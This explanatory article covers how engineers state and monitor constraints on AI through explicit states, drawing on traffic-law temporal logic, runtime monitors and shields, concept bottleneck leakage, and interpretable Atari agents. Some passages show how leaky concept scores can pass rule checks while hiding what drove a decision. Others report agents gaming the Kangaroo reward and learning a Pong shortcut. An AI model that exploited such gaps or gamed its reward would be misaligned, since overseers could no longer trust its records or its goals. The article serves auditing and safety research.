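# Stating and Monitoring Constraints on AI over Explicit States: Concept Bottlenecks, Shields and Runtime Monitors

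## What an explicit state is, and where a constraint can attach to it

An explicit state is a record of the current situation that a program keeps in terms a person can read, such as which objects are present, where they are, and what condition each one is in. Many AI systems don't keep one. A neural network, a large set of numbers that engineers tune on examples, can turn camera images into steering commands, and nothing in between has to correspond to "bus" or "red light". This makes it hard to impose a constraint, a rule about what the system must or must not do, because people write rules with words like "bus". Several lines of research therefore add a readable record, inside the system or next to it, in the hope of making constraints easier to write down, check and enforce. The system may perform less well as a result.

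### The basic terms on one street

A self-driving car comes up behind a school bus that has stopped to let children off. The *state* is the full situation, including things no sensor picks up, such as a child hidden in front of the bus. The *observation* is what the sensors deliver, mostly pixels. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns observations into actions such as braking. An *end-to-end policy* is one that engineers train as a single piece, from raw input to action, without requiring a human-readable step in between.

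A *state abstraction* maps each full state to a smaller description and treats many states as the same. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the simple example of keeping only an agent's y coordinate on a grid, which merges all the positions in a row. On the street, an abstraction might keep whether the bus has stopped and drop the colour of the houses. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a policy that works only from the abstraction has to behave identically in all the states the abstraction merges.

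A *concept* is a named feature that a person can understand, such as "stop arm out" or "distance to the bus". A *predicate* is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment. "Stop arm out" is already a predicate, and comparing a distance with a threshold produces one. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, define each concept as a function from states to 0 or 1, and treat a set of concepts as a special case of state abstraction. Five such concepts can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 situations. *Grounding* means working out the values of the concepts from raw input, such as the three million numbers in a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

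### One line over predicates

Every US state bans passing a stopped school bus from behind while its stop arm is out and its red lights are flashing, according to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo's robotaxis have broken this rule in real traffic. The Arizona Legislature's *28-857. School bus signs; overtaking and passing school bus* requires a driver approaching a stopped school bus from either direction to stop before reaching it if the bus is showing its stop signal and flashing lights. The driver must then wait until the bus moves again or the signal and lights go off. Drivers on a separate roadway need not stop, but a two-way turn lane down the middle does not make the two sides separate.

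Engineers often use temporal logic to turn such a text into a *specification*, a constraint precise enough for a machine to check. Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed the most common version as a way to check computer programs. Three of its operators are enough here. "Always p" is true if p holds now and at every later step. "Next p" is true if p holds one step from now. "Eventually p" is true if p holds now or at some later step.

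Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used this logic for German motorway rules, with a recipe that carries over to the bus. They split the rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must do), add each exception to the premise with a "not" in front, and break everything down into predicates. For Arizona this gives:

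*always (if bus-ahead and bus-stopped and arm-out and lights-flashing and not separate-roadway, then next not level-with-bus)*

Here "bus-ahead" means the car has not yet reached the bus, and "level-with-bus" means it is level with the bus or past it. "Bus-ahead" stays true while the car stays behind the bus, so the rule applies again at every step until the bus drives off or the signals stop.

Writing the formula requires decisions that the statute leaves open. The formula lets the car proceed as soon as either the arm is withdrawn or the lights go off, but the statute's wording can also mean that both must happen first. A car two metres away at full speed when the arm swings out cannot comply, so a usable version would need a predicate for whether the car can still stop. Texas needs a different formula because a bus there counts as signalling if it shows either flashing red lights or a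 stop sign, according to Texas DPS's *DPS Bolsters Efforts to Increase School Bus Safety* (2018). An engineer can turn the Arizona formula into the Texas one by replacing one "and" with "or". An end-to-end policy has no such word to replace, so the engineer would have to change its training and then test whether its driving had changed too.

The rule has no obvious form when stated over pixels. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the inputs of vision networks, which are too low-level for a specification to refer to, and to their internal computations, which are mostly uninterpreted. Defining terms such as "pedestrian" does not help much. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, and observes that each of these is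 as hard to specify as the pedestrian. The Arizona statute is unusually exact about the stop signal, which it defines as an 18-inch reflective octagon with white letters at least five inches high on red. But that octagon fills a large patch of the image up close and a few pixels from far away, it looks squashed from the side, and a passing truck can hide it.

In practice, a trained detector supplies each predicate, and the detector can be wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls such detectors brittle and notes that each new word in the rules may require another one. Its alternative uses no named concepts. A pretrained network turns each camera frame into a vector, a list of numbers, and the predicate is true if that vector is close enough to the vectors of some reference pictures. In the paper's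 worked example, a robot's gripper must not be holding an object, and the rule fails when the distance rises from 0.403 to 0.427, past a threshold of 0.409. This makes it possible to write rules over something closer to raw input, but a person who reads "within 0.409 of these pictures" still has to trust that the network groups scenes the way people do.

Even with perfect detectors, someone has to decide what each predicate means. Esterle and colleagues found no official value for "dense traffic" that an automated car could use, so they defined it as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. They tested their rules on recordings of human driving, which exposed errors in the predicates. After they corrected the errors, about one in four lane changes broke the safe-distance rule. That could mean that people drive badly or that the definition is stricter than the law intends, and we can't tell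 which from the formula alone.

### Two places to put the description

Researchers use explicit states in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, a *concept bottleneck*, one component turns the camera image into concept values, and the policy computes an action, such as braking, from those values alone. This permits an *intervention*, in which a person changes "arm out: no" to "arm out: yes" and reruns the policy.

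In the other design, the policy still gets the whole camera feed, and a separate program checks the abstraction against the rule. If the program only watches and reports, it is a *runtime monitor*. If it can block or replace an action that could lead to a violation, it is a *shield*. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) similarly distinguishes passive monitors from "enforcers", which wrap around a system and suppress or insert actions on its behalf. An enforcer should be sound, meaning that it always enforces the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't interfere with a well-behaved system. A planner in the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) works much like a shield. When it detects a no-passing zone, it removes overtaking from the available manoeuvres.

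Both designs depend on grounding, but they fail differently. If the detector misses the stop arm, a bottleneck policy cannot recover that evidence. An unrestricted policy still has the pixels and may stop anyway, but if it doesn't, the monitor won't flag the violation. The bottleneck makes it easier to explain why the car stopped, because only the listed concepts can have affected the decision (provided that their values carry no more information than their names describe). A monitor's log can record a correct stop even when the policy braked for a shadow.

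### Specify, audit, enforce

"The system has a constraint" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

To *specify* a constraint is to write it precisely enough for a machine to check, and in a way that matches what people meant. The Arizona line is easily precise enough. Checking whether it matches the intent takes lawyers and replays of real driving.

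A person *audits* a system by checking that it follows the rule, either in advance or from a record of what it did. What the record contains limits what the person can check. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives examples of systems whose faulty and fault-free runs produce exactly the same observations, so no monitor could tell them apart. Similarly, if a driving log leaves out the stop arm, a lawful pass and an unlawful one look identical in it.

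The form of a rule also determines which verdicts a monitor can reach. Bollig's monitors return true, false or unknown. If a car breaks an "always" rule, the log shows when, but no finite drive proves that the car will always obey. A log can confirm the rule "the car eventually moves on" but can never refute it, because a car that has waited an hour might still leave. If a rule requires something to happen again and again forever, the monitor can never return true or false. Adding a deadline, as in "moves on within 60 seconds", lets a monitor detect when the car breaks the rule.

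To *enforce* a rule is to prevent its violation, which requires a component with control over the action and enough warning to use it. A monitor that detects the violation only as the car draws level with the bus has successfully audited the rule but has not enforced it. A shield can perfectly enforce a badly specified rule, for instance by stopping the car for every parked bus.

### What the description costs

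The *capability cost* is the performance a system loses through the bottleneck, shield or monitor. A single figure for it is hard to interpret, because a poor result may come from a description that lacks something or from a policy that makes poor use of it. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, separate the causes. They study a controller that chooses how a language model should respond, but the arithmetic applies to any chooser with a limited input. Each choice in each state has a loss between 0 and 1, and the *risk* is the average loss over the states that occur. They compare four risks, each at least as large as the one before:

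- R_full, from the best choice in every state, made with the full state in view;
- R_abs, from the best possible rule that receives only the abstraction;
- R_fam, from the best rule within an allowed family, say rules simple enough for a person to read;
- R_trained, from the rule that training actually produced.

The total excess then splits exactly:

R_trained − R_full = (R_abs − R_full) + (R_fam − R_abs) + (R_trained − R_fam)

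The terms on the right measure missing information, restricted rules and imperfect fitting, in that order. Li and Shen call the first term the *information gap*.

Their example has two situations. In one, the system has verified that the user is authorised, and it should assist. In the other, the evidence is missing, and it should ask for clarification. If both give the controller the same input, it must treat them the same way. With invented losses, and both situations equally common, the numbers might be:

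| | Assist | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation verified | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Evidence missing | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A controller that sees the full state can achieve a risk of 0. One that cannot tell the situations apart does best by always asking, at a risk of 0.1, and choosing at random between options does not improve on that. The information gap is therefore 0.1. If the designers allow only rules that assist or refuse, the best one always refuses, with a risk of 0.4, so the restriction adds 0.3. If training then yields a controller that always assists, its risk is 0.5, and imperfect fitting accounts for the last 0.1. Better training can remove that 0.1, and a wider family of rules can remove the 0.3. Closing the information gap requires changing the input, for example by adding the concept "authorisation on record".

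Merging states is harmless when the same action is right in all of them, so a good abstraction can be very small. Raman and colleagues count a concept as relevant to a decision if dropping it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions. They also use the result that if merged states never differ by more than ε in the long-run value of any action, the best policy on the abstraction loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in long-run value. Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With γ at 0.99 the bound is 20,000 times ε, so for long tasks it guarantees little unless the merged states are almost interchangeable.

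Checking merged states two at a time can miss a conflict. Li and Shen describe three states: in the first, the best choices are asking or assisting; in the second, asking or refusing; and in the third, assisting or refusing. Any two of these states share a best choice, but no choice is best in all three.

Most experiments compare two trained systems, one with the restriction and one without. The difference in their performance reflects both the information gap and each system's fitting errors. The unrestricted system's errors may be larger, since three million numbers are harder to learn from than five. A system with a bottleneck can therefore discard useful information and still perform as well as the unrestricted system, or better.

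A monitor that only raises alarms does not affect the policy's performance, but a shield does, because its decisions also depend on a limited input. Without the "separate-roadway" predicate, a shield cannot distinguish an offence from lawfully driving past a bus on the far side of a divided highway, so it must block both or allow both.

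## Bird and X-ray classifiers that must name concepts first

The concept bottleneck comes from image classification, where the output is a label instead of an action such as braking. Some image collections include the true value of every concept as well as the true label, which makes it easier to check whether a concept's value means what its name says. In 2009 researchers were already building recognisers for faces and animals that predicted named attributes first, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) with a simple method that works on almost any network. They give one of its layers one unit per concept and train each unit to match its concept.

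### Two maps and three ways to train them

A bottleneck model consists of two maps. The map g takes an image x and produces a score for each of k concepts. The map f takes those scores and produces the label, so the model's prediction is f(g(x)).

Each training example lists an image x, its true concept values c and its true label y. Let L_C be the penalty for wrong concepts, added up over all k of them, and L_Y the penalty for a wrong label. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes, each of which minimises a sum over the training examples:

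- *Independent*: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimises L_Y(f(c), y). Here f learns from true concept values, although in use it receives g's predictions.
- *Sequential*: g trains in the same way and then stays fixed, while f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y). This lets f adapt to g's typical mistakes.
- *Joint*: f and g together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c).

λ sets how much weight the joint model's training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. As λ approaches 0, the joint model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network, and as λ grows large, it approaches the sequential model.

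Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 bird photos. The label for a knee is a four-step grade of arthritis severity, and the ten concepts are findings radiologists use to assign it, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The label for a bird is one of 200 species, and the 112 concepts are yes-or-no attributes such as "black wings". The bird attributes were noisy, so the researchers gave every photo of a species the attributes that most photos of that species had.

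| Training | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Average error per bird concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard (no concepts) | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The knee error is a root mean square, roughly a typical miss on a scale from 0 to 3. The bottleneck does not increase this error, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard model. On birds, the joint model is 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard model, and the other two are more than 6 points less accurate.

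Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why a bottleneck can help. They analyse a simple linear case in which the label depends on the input only through the concepts. With d input numbers, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the label, they find that with plentiful data

excess error of the independent bottleneck ÷ excess error of the standard model ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

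If there are a hundred times fewer concepts than inputs and the concepts are ten times less noisy than the label, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the limit rises to about 0.5. It approaches 1, where no gain is guaranteed, only when the concepts are far noisier than the label or nearly as numerous as the inputs.

The bottleneck also helped when the backgrounds changed. The researchers pasted each bird species onto the same kind of background throughout training, then reshuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model's error was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. A concept such as "black wings" applies to many species and so appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor clue to the concept.

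Interventions worked well on the knee X-rays. Replacing just two predicted findings with the radiologist's values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gained most when all ten findings were replaced, as expected, because its f was trained on true values. But a joint knee model with λ set to 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true concepts, even though it is meant to base its predictions on them.

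### How a score carries more than its name says

For each concept, such as black wings, the sequential and joint bird models pass f a real number instead of a yes or no. A real number can carry more information than a yes or no, and the extra information that reaches f this way is called *leakage*.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate it with a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". With invented scores, it might work like this:

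| Photo | "Fur" | "Tail" | Read as yes or no | Fur minus tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.98 | 0.96 | yes, yes | +0.02 |
| Dog | 0.96 | 0.98 | yes, yes | −0.02 |

Both animals have fur and a tail, so no classifier could do better than chance from the true concepts alone. But g takes the pixels as input and can distinguish the animals. It slightly lowers one score depending on the animal, f outputs "cat" whenever the difference between the scores is positive, and the model is always right.

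Joint training rewards this arrangement. Under the usual logarithmic loss, lowering one score from 0.98 to 0.96 adds ln(0.98/0.96) ≈ 0.02 to the concept loss. Multiplying by λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, reduces that to 0.0002. Guessing the label at even odds adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the label loss, while a confident correct answer adds almost nothing.

A person who reads the concepts sees "fur, tail" for both animals, which is correct. If that person then confirms that the dog has fur by setting "fur" to 1, the difference becomes +0.02 and the model changes its answer from "dog", which was right, to "cat".

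Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for this in the knee models by leaving only one concept in the bottleneck. They compared each model with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. For the eighth concept, the predictor's error was 0.78 and the joint model's was 0.45. The joint models' errors stayed between 0.44 and 0.50 across all ten concepts, so the choice of concept hardly mattered. The independent and sequential models' errors were mostly close to those of the predictor given the true value.

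In the same experiment, a predictor given the true values of all ten concepts had an error of 0.16, against 0.42 for the full joint model. The independent model uses the same f as that predictor, so its error would also be 0.16 if an expert corrected every finding.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. In both the independent and joint models, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This is weaker evidence, because Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that saliency methods are ill-suited to bottlenecks. The labels may also partly explain the maps. If every crow is labelled black-winged even when its wings are out of sight, a model can predict "black wings" by recognising the crow.

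In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits to show that leakage doesn't require joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts. Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so they can't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. They trained g on the concepts alone, froze it, and trained f on its scores. With those scores, f was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

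Leakage occurs because a score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, so it reflects roughly where the image sits among all the digits. That position is a good predictor of whether the digit is odd or even. Mahinpei and colleagues also created meaningless concepts by dividing the space of images at random. These leaked too, and adding more of them increased the leakage. High accuracy from a bottleneck model is therefore poor evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task.

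Havasi and colleagues found the most extreme case, a joint bird model with λ at 0.01 that got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1% of photos but named the species correctly in 82.1%. An average error of 3% per concept, as in the table above, means three or four wrong concepts per bird.

In the forum post *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, bird models trained end to end encoded extra, hidden information in very similar ways from run to run. Most of it was in the scores for concepts that have nearly the same value for every bird, so an auditor may want to inspect those scores first.

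### Putting a number on leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label y that the scores ĉ provide beyond the yes-or-no concepts c:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H stands for uncertainty, measured here in bits. In the cat and dog example, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about the label and the scores remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

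*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leakage about the label from leakage between concepts, where the score for "tail" also contains information about "claws". *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies both kinds of measure to four architectures. For leakage about the label, a plain bottleneck scored 0.052, and models that represent each concept with a richer code scored about 0.10. An "energy-based" model scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts. A low leakage score is a good sign only if the model uses its concepts to predict the label.

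### The remedies and their prices

A simple remedy is to give f only a yes or no for each concept (a *hard* concept) instead of a score (a *soft* concept). In the bird experiments by Havasi and colleagues, a hard model identified species with 79.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the best soft model. The hard model got every concept right in 68.0% of photos, compared with 47.9% for the soft model.

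Most of the 3.2 points were recoverable. The hard model predicted each concept separately and could not learn, for example, that fur rules out scales. It wasn't short of information, because the concept list in this experiment was complete. When Havasi and colleagues let each concept prediction take the earlier ones into account, species accuracy rose to 81.7%, and the share of photos with every concept right rose to 81.4%. Training took about five times as much computing time as it did for the soft models.

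Hard concepts can leak information too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the digits. Each answer divides the space of images in two, so enough answers together locate an image quite precisely.

When the concept list is incomplete, a hard model lacks some of the information it needs to classify an image. Havasi and colleagues add a *side channel*, a set of unnamed yes-or-no units that the model learns to use during training. With 100 such units for birds, the hard model again matched the soft model's accuracy. Part of each decision then has no readable explanation, but an operator can see how much the model relies on the channel and can switch it off, losing the accuracy it added.

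Researchers disagree about whether side channels make interventions less effective. Koh and colleagues worried that a side channel might duplicate a concept, so that correcting the concept would change little. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and interventions. Havasi and colleagues, however, found corrections as effective with a side channel as in a model with the full concept list, except on birds, where they were somewhat less effective when only one or two groups of concepts were named.

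A third remedy changes the training objective. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the usual loss requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information, so the labeled layer isn't actually a bottleneck. They point out that, in the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective perfectly.

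Their fix penalises any information a unit carries about the image beyond its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the unit towards +3 for every image that has the concept and towards −3 for every image that lacks it, and random noise blurs any small differences that remain. To test the fix, they withheld some known attributes from the concept list and measured what share of the uncertainty about those attributes the units removed, beyond what the listed concepts already explained. The table compares an ordinary joint bottleneck with their strictest setting.

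| Images | Leakage, ordinary → strict | Label accuracy, ordinary → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| Robot-arm scenes (MPI3D) | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the task is to name an object's shape, and the concepts describe other properties of the scene. The true concepts contain almost no information about shape, so the ordinary model relied on leakage for its perfect score. The fall to 30% shows the information gap that leakage had hidden. On photographs, accuracy falls by only about 2 to 4 points, but most of the measured leakage remains. Almudévar and colleagues concede that leakage is hard to remove completely when images vary a lot.

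On Shapes3D, a milder setting of the same penalty cut leakage about the withheld attributes to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly. The test had tracked other attributes and missed the leaked information about shape, which is a reason for caution about all such measurements.

Leakage can be reduced without making the concepts worse. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a training method with a leakage penalty lowered leakage about the label by 30% and halved the concept error.

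*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to eliminate leakage. Concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can think of every relevant feature beforehand. A model without leakage must then be inaccurate, and its concepts still won't fully explain the label. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when people correct its concepts, and argues that training can achieve this by also minimising the label error the model makes when all concepts are set to their true values.

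This answer suits someone who wants a useful diagnostic assistant better than someone who wants to constrain the system, because a model can respond properly to corrections and still base its uncorrected decisions on information outside the named concepts. Benign leakage may also become harmful when conditions change. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* found that leading concept models failed to improve properly after corrections when the images were unlike those in training, and it proposed a model designed to avoid this.

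### What happens to a rule over leaky concepts

Suppose a hospital adopts the rule "never grade a knee as severe unless it has bone spurs or a narrowed joint space". The rule is easy to specify because both findings are concepts in the bottleneck. It also looks easy to enforce, since a few lines of code can block any "severe" grade that comes with neither finding.

Leakage undermines the rule in two ways. First, the model may have learned to raise its "bone spurs" score whenever the rest of the image suggests severe disease, because that helps f get the grade right. The code then accepts the record "bone spurs: yes, grade: severe" even though the knee may have no spurs. Second, the spurs may be real, but the grade may depend on other information encoded in the exact value of the score. The grade then satisfies the rule, but the record is misleading about why the model gave that grade.

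The problem is worse for a rule about what the model may use. The hospital might require that the grade depend only on the ten findings, and never on which clinic took the X-ray. A true bottleneck would guarantee this by construction, as long as the findings didn't reveal the clinic. In a leaky model, the value for "bone spurs" might be 0.91 for one clinic and 0.93 for another, and no rule over the named values would detect that the grade depended on the clinic.

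Hard concepts make the audit much easier. If each of the ten findings were a yes or no, f would have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs, and a program could check them all against the rule. With soft scores, testing those 1,024 combinations doesn't show what f does when a score is 0.91. An auditor would still have to compare g's answers with expert readings of the same images, since even a perfect check of f can't show whether g's "bone spurs: yes" is true.

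### Writing rules for a classifier that has no bottleneck

Most vision models in use have no concept layer. Mangal and colleagues, who attributed the difficulty of specifying vision systems to low-level inputs, built a language for stating rules about such models. Its basic statement compares the strength of two concepts in an image. For example, the rule "If the model predicts truck, then wheels > ears" requires that any image the model classifies as a truck look more like something with wheels than something with ears.

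The concept strengths come from CLIP, a second network trained on captioned pictures to give an image and a matching caption similar vectors. Mangal and colleagues average the vectors of several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a direction for "metallic". The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the concept's direction. To apply this to an ordinary classifier, they fit a linear map from the classifier's internal vectors, each 512 numbers long, to CLIP's.

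Checking a rule then means searching for a counterexample, a vector that the classifier labels "truck" although "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels". The classifier's last stage and the translation are both linear, so a standard solver finishes within seconds. The solver searches within boxes that span the range of internal values seen in images of each class.

The rules mostly failed over the large boxes. The violations shrank when the box covered only correctly classified images, and further in smaller boxes, but the boxes where every rule held contained only one image each. Many counterexamples are probably harmless, since a box also includes vectors that no real picture would produce. The translation also adds errors. In one case, CLIP correctly labelled a picture as a plane but labelled the classifier's translated vector for it as a ship.

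Even a successful proof would show only that vectors labelled "truck" also resemble "wheels" more than "ears". The classifier could still ignore wheels altogether. Koh and colleagues had raised a similar objection to reading concepts out of finished networks. When they tried it on a standard bird model, the average concept error was 9.3%, about three times that of a bottleneck, and they had no clean way to change one concept and see whether the label changed. Mangal and colleagues suggest checking their rules on each image as it arrives, which would at least remove the need to define a region in advance.

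## Atari agents that decide from objects and relations

Unlike a bird classifier, which gives one answer per photo, an agent that plays a video game chooses an action many times a second. The right choice usually depends on the relative positions and motion of several objects, such as whether a ball is above or below a paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents a concept bottleneck for this kind of task. Its agents, called SCoBots, play games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. These games are the most common test of *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Here the reward is mostly the game's score.

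### From frames to a decision tree

A SCoBot chooses each action in three steps:

1. A detector turns the latest frames into a list of objects. Each object has a class, such as "ball", and properties such as its current position, its previous position, its size and its colour.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations from the list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one object.
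3. An action selector uses the relations to pick a button.

Pong is a table-tennis game in which each side moves a paddle up and down. The selector might choose "up" when the relations show that the ball is 20 pixels above the player's paddle and rising by 4 pixels per step. Training doesn't change the formulas for these relations, so "distance" always means the distance between the two detected objects. This prevents the leakage found in bird classifiers, as long as the detector's output contains nothing beyond the properties it names.

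Delfosse and colleagues first train the selector as a small neural network, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then train a decision tree to imitate the network. The tree tests one number at a time against a threshold, so a person can follow the path that led to any action. In a skiing game, for example, the tree chose "right" because the skier was more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

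The tree depends on the relations more than the network does. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them and kept only the object properties, the network did clearly worse in one of nine games, and the tree did worse in six. A network can subtract one coordinate from another, but a tree that tests one coordinate at a time needs many tests to approximate a distance.

An expert can guide a SCoBot before training by deleting objects, properties, relations or buttons that seem irrelevant. The expert can also add a reward, a sum of relation values with weights the expert chooses.

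### The scores, and what they were compared with

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine games for 20 million frames each, with three training runs per game. For comparison, they used PPO to train a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, on pixels alone. The table gives average scores.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Pixel network, same settings | Pixel network, older settings | Human |
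|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 51 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −4,336 |
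| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.3 |

Under the same settings, both kinds of SCoBot have higher average scores than the pixel network in seven games, although some differences, such as those in Pong, are within the spread between runs. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as pixel agents.

Results under the older settings make that conclusion less certain. Those settings clip large rewards during training and use an earlier version of the game software. The newer version repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, but the earlier one does not. Under the older settings, the same kind of pixel network outscored both SCoBots in five games, and in Kangaroo it scored nearly 17 times what it did under the newer settings. Delfosse and colleagues did not run SCoBots under the older settings, so nobody knows whether the SCoBots would have improved as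 much. But the pixel network in the main comparison was clearly far from the best possible with pixel input. Its design dates from 2015, and by 2020 larger pixel-based systems had beaten human scores in all the standard Atari games.

Guidance also lowered the score in Boxing, from 97.1 to 69.0. The expert's hand-shortened list left out previous positions and velocities, so the agent could no longer tell how the boxers were moving, which may explain the drop.

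### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The unguided Pong agent scored 17.2 out of a possible 21, and nothing about its play looked wrong. When Delfosse and colleagues read its decision tree, they found that it mostly compared the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. The paddle may be the better guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

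They then tested the agents in two altered versions of Pong. One hides the opponent, which keeps playing, and the other freezes the opponent after it returns the ball. With the opponent hidden, the scores of both the SCoBot and the pixel network fell to the level of random play, which suggests that the pixel network had learned a shortcut similar to the SCoBot's.

Importance maps, also called saliency maps, are the usual way to inspect a pixel network, but they had not revealed that the agent uses the opponent's paddle as a substitute for the ball. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, so a person looking at one would conclude that the agent was watching the right things.

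Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent fixed the problem. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play with the opponent hidden. It won by returning the ball at steep angles, which made the ball hard for the opponent to reach. A pixel network has no list of objects, so an engineer would have to remove the opponent from the images or train on altered games.

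This is good evidence that an explicit state helps with auditing. The tree suggested a specific fault, the altered games confirmed it, and a one-line change fixed it. A person still had to notice that the comparison was odd and work out why it succeeded.

Shortcuts like this are common. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested a range of agents on about 30 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes make a game easier. For example, one version of Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, stops all the cars. Every type of agent scored worse overall on the altered games, while people adapted far better. SCoBots' scores fell the least, by 20%, so choosing from objects and relations reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. IMPALA, a pixel agent with a more complex network, still averaged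 above human level on the altered games.

### Correcting a goal is different from enforcing a limit

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there and fight. To restore the intended goal, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward calculated from concepts. The mother's height shows which floor she is on, and the agent is rewarded for moving her left or right towards the way up, plus a smaller amount for moving her upwards. The guided agent completed the level every time, while the unguided SCoBot and the pixel network earned fair scores without completing it.

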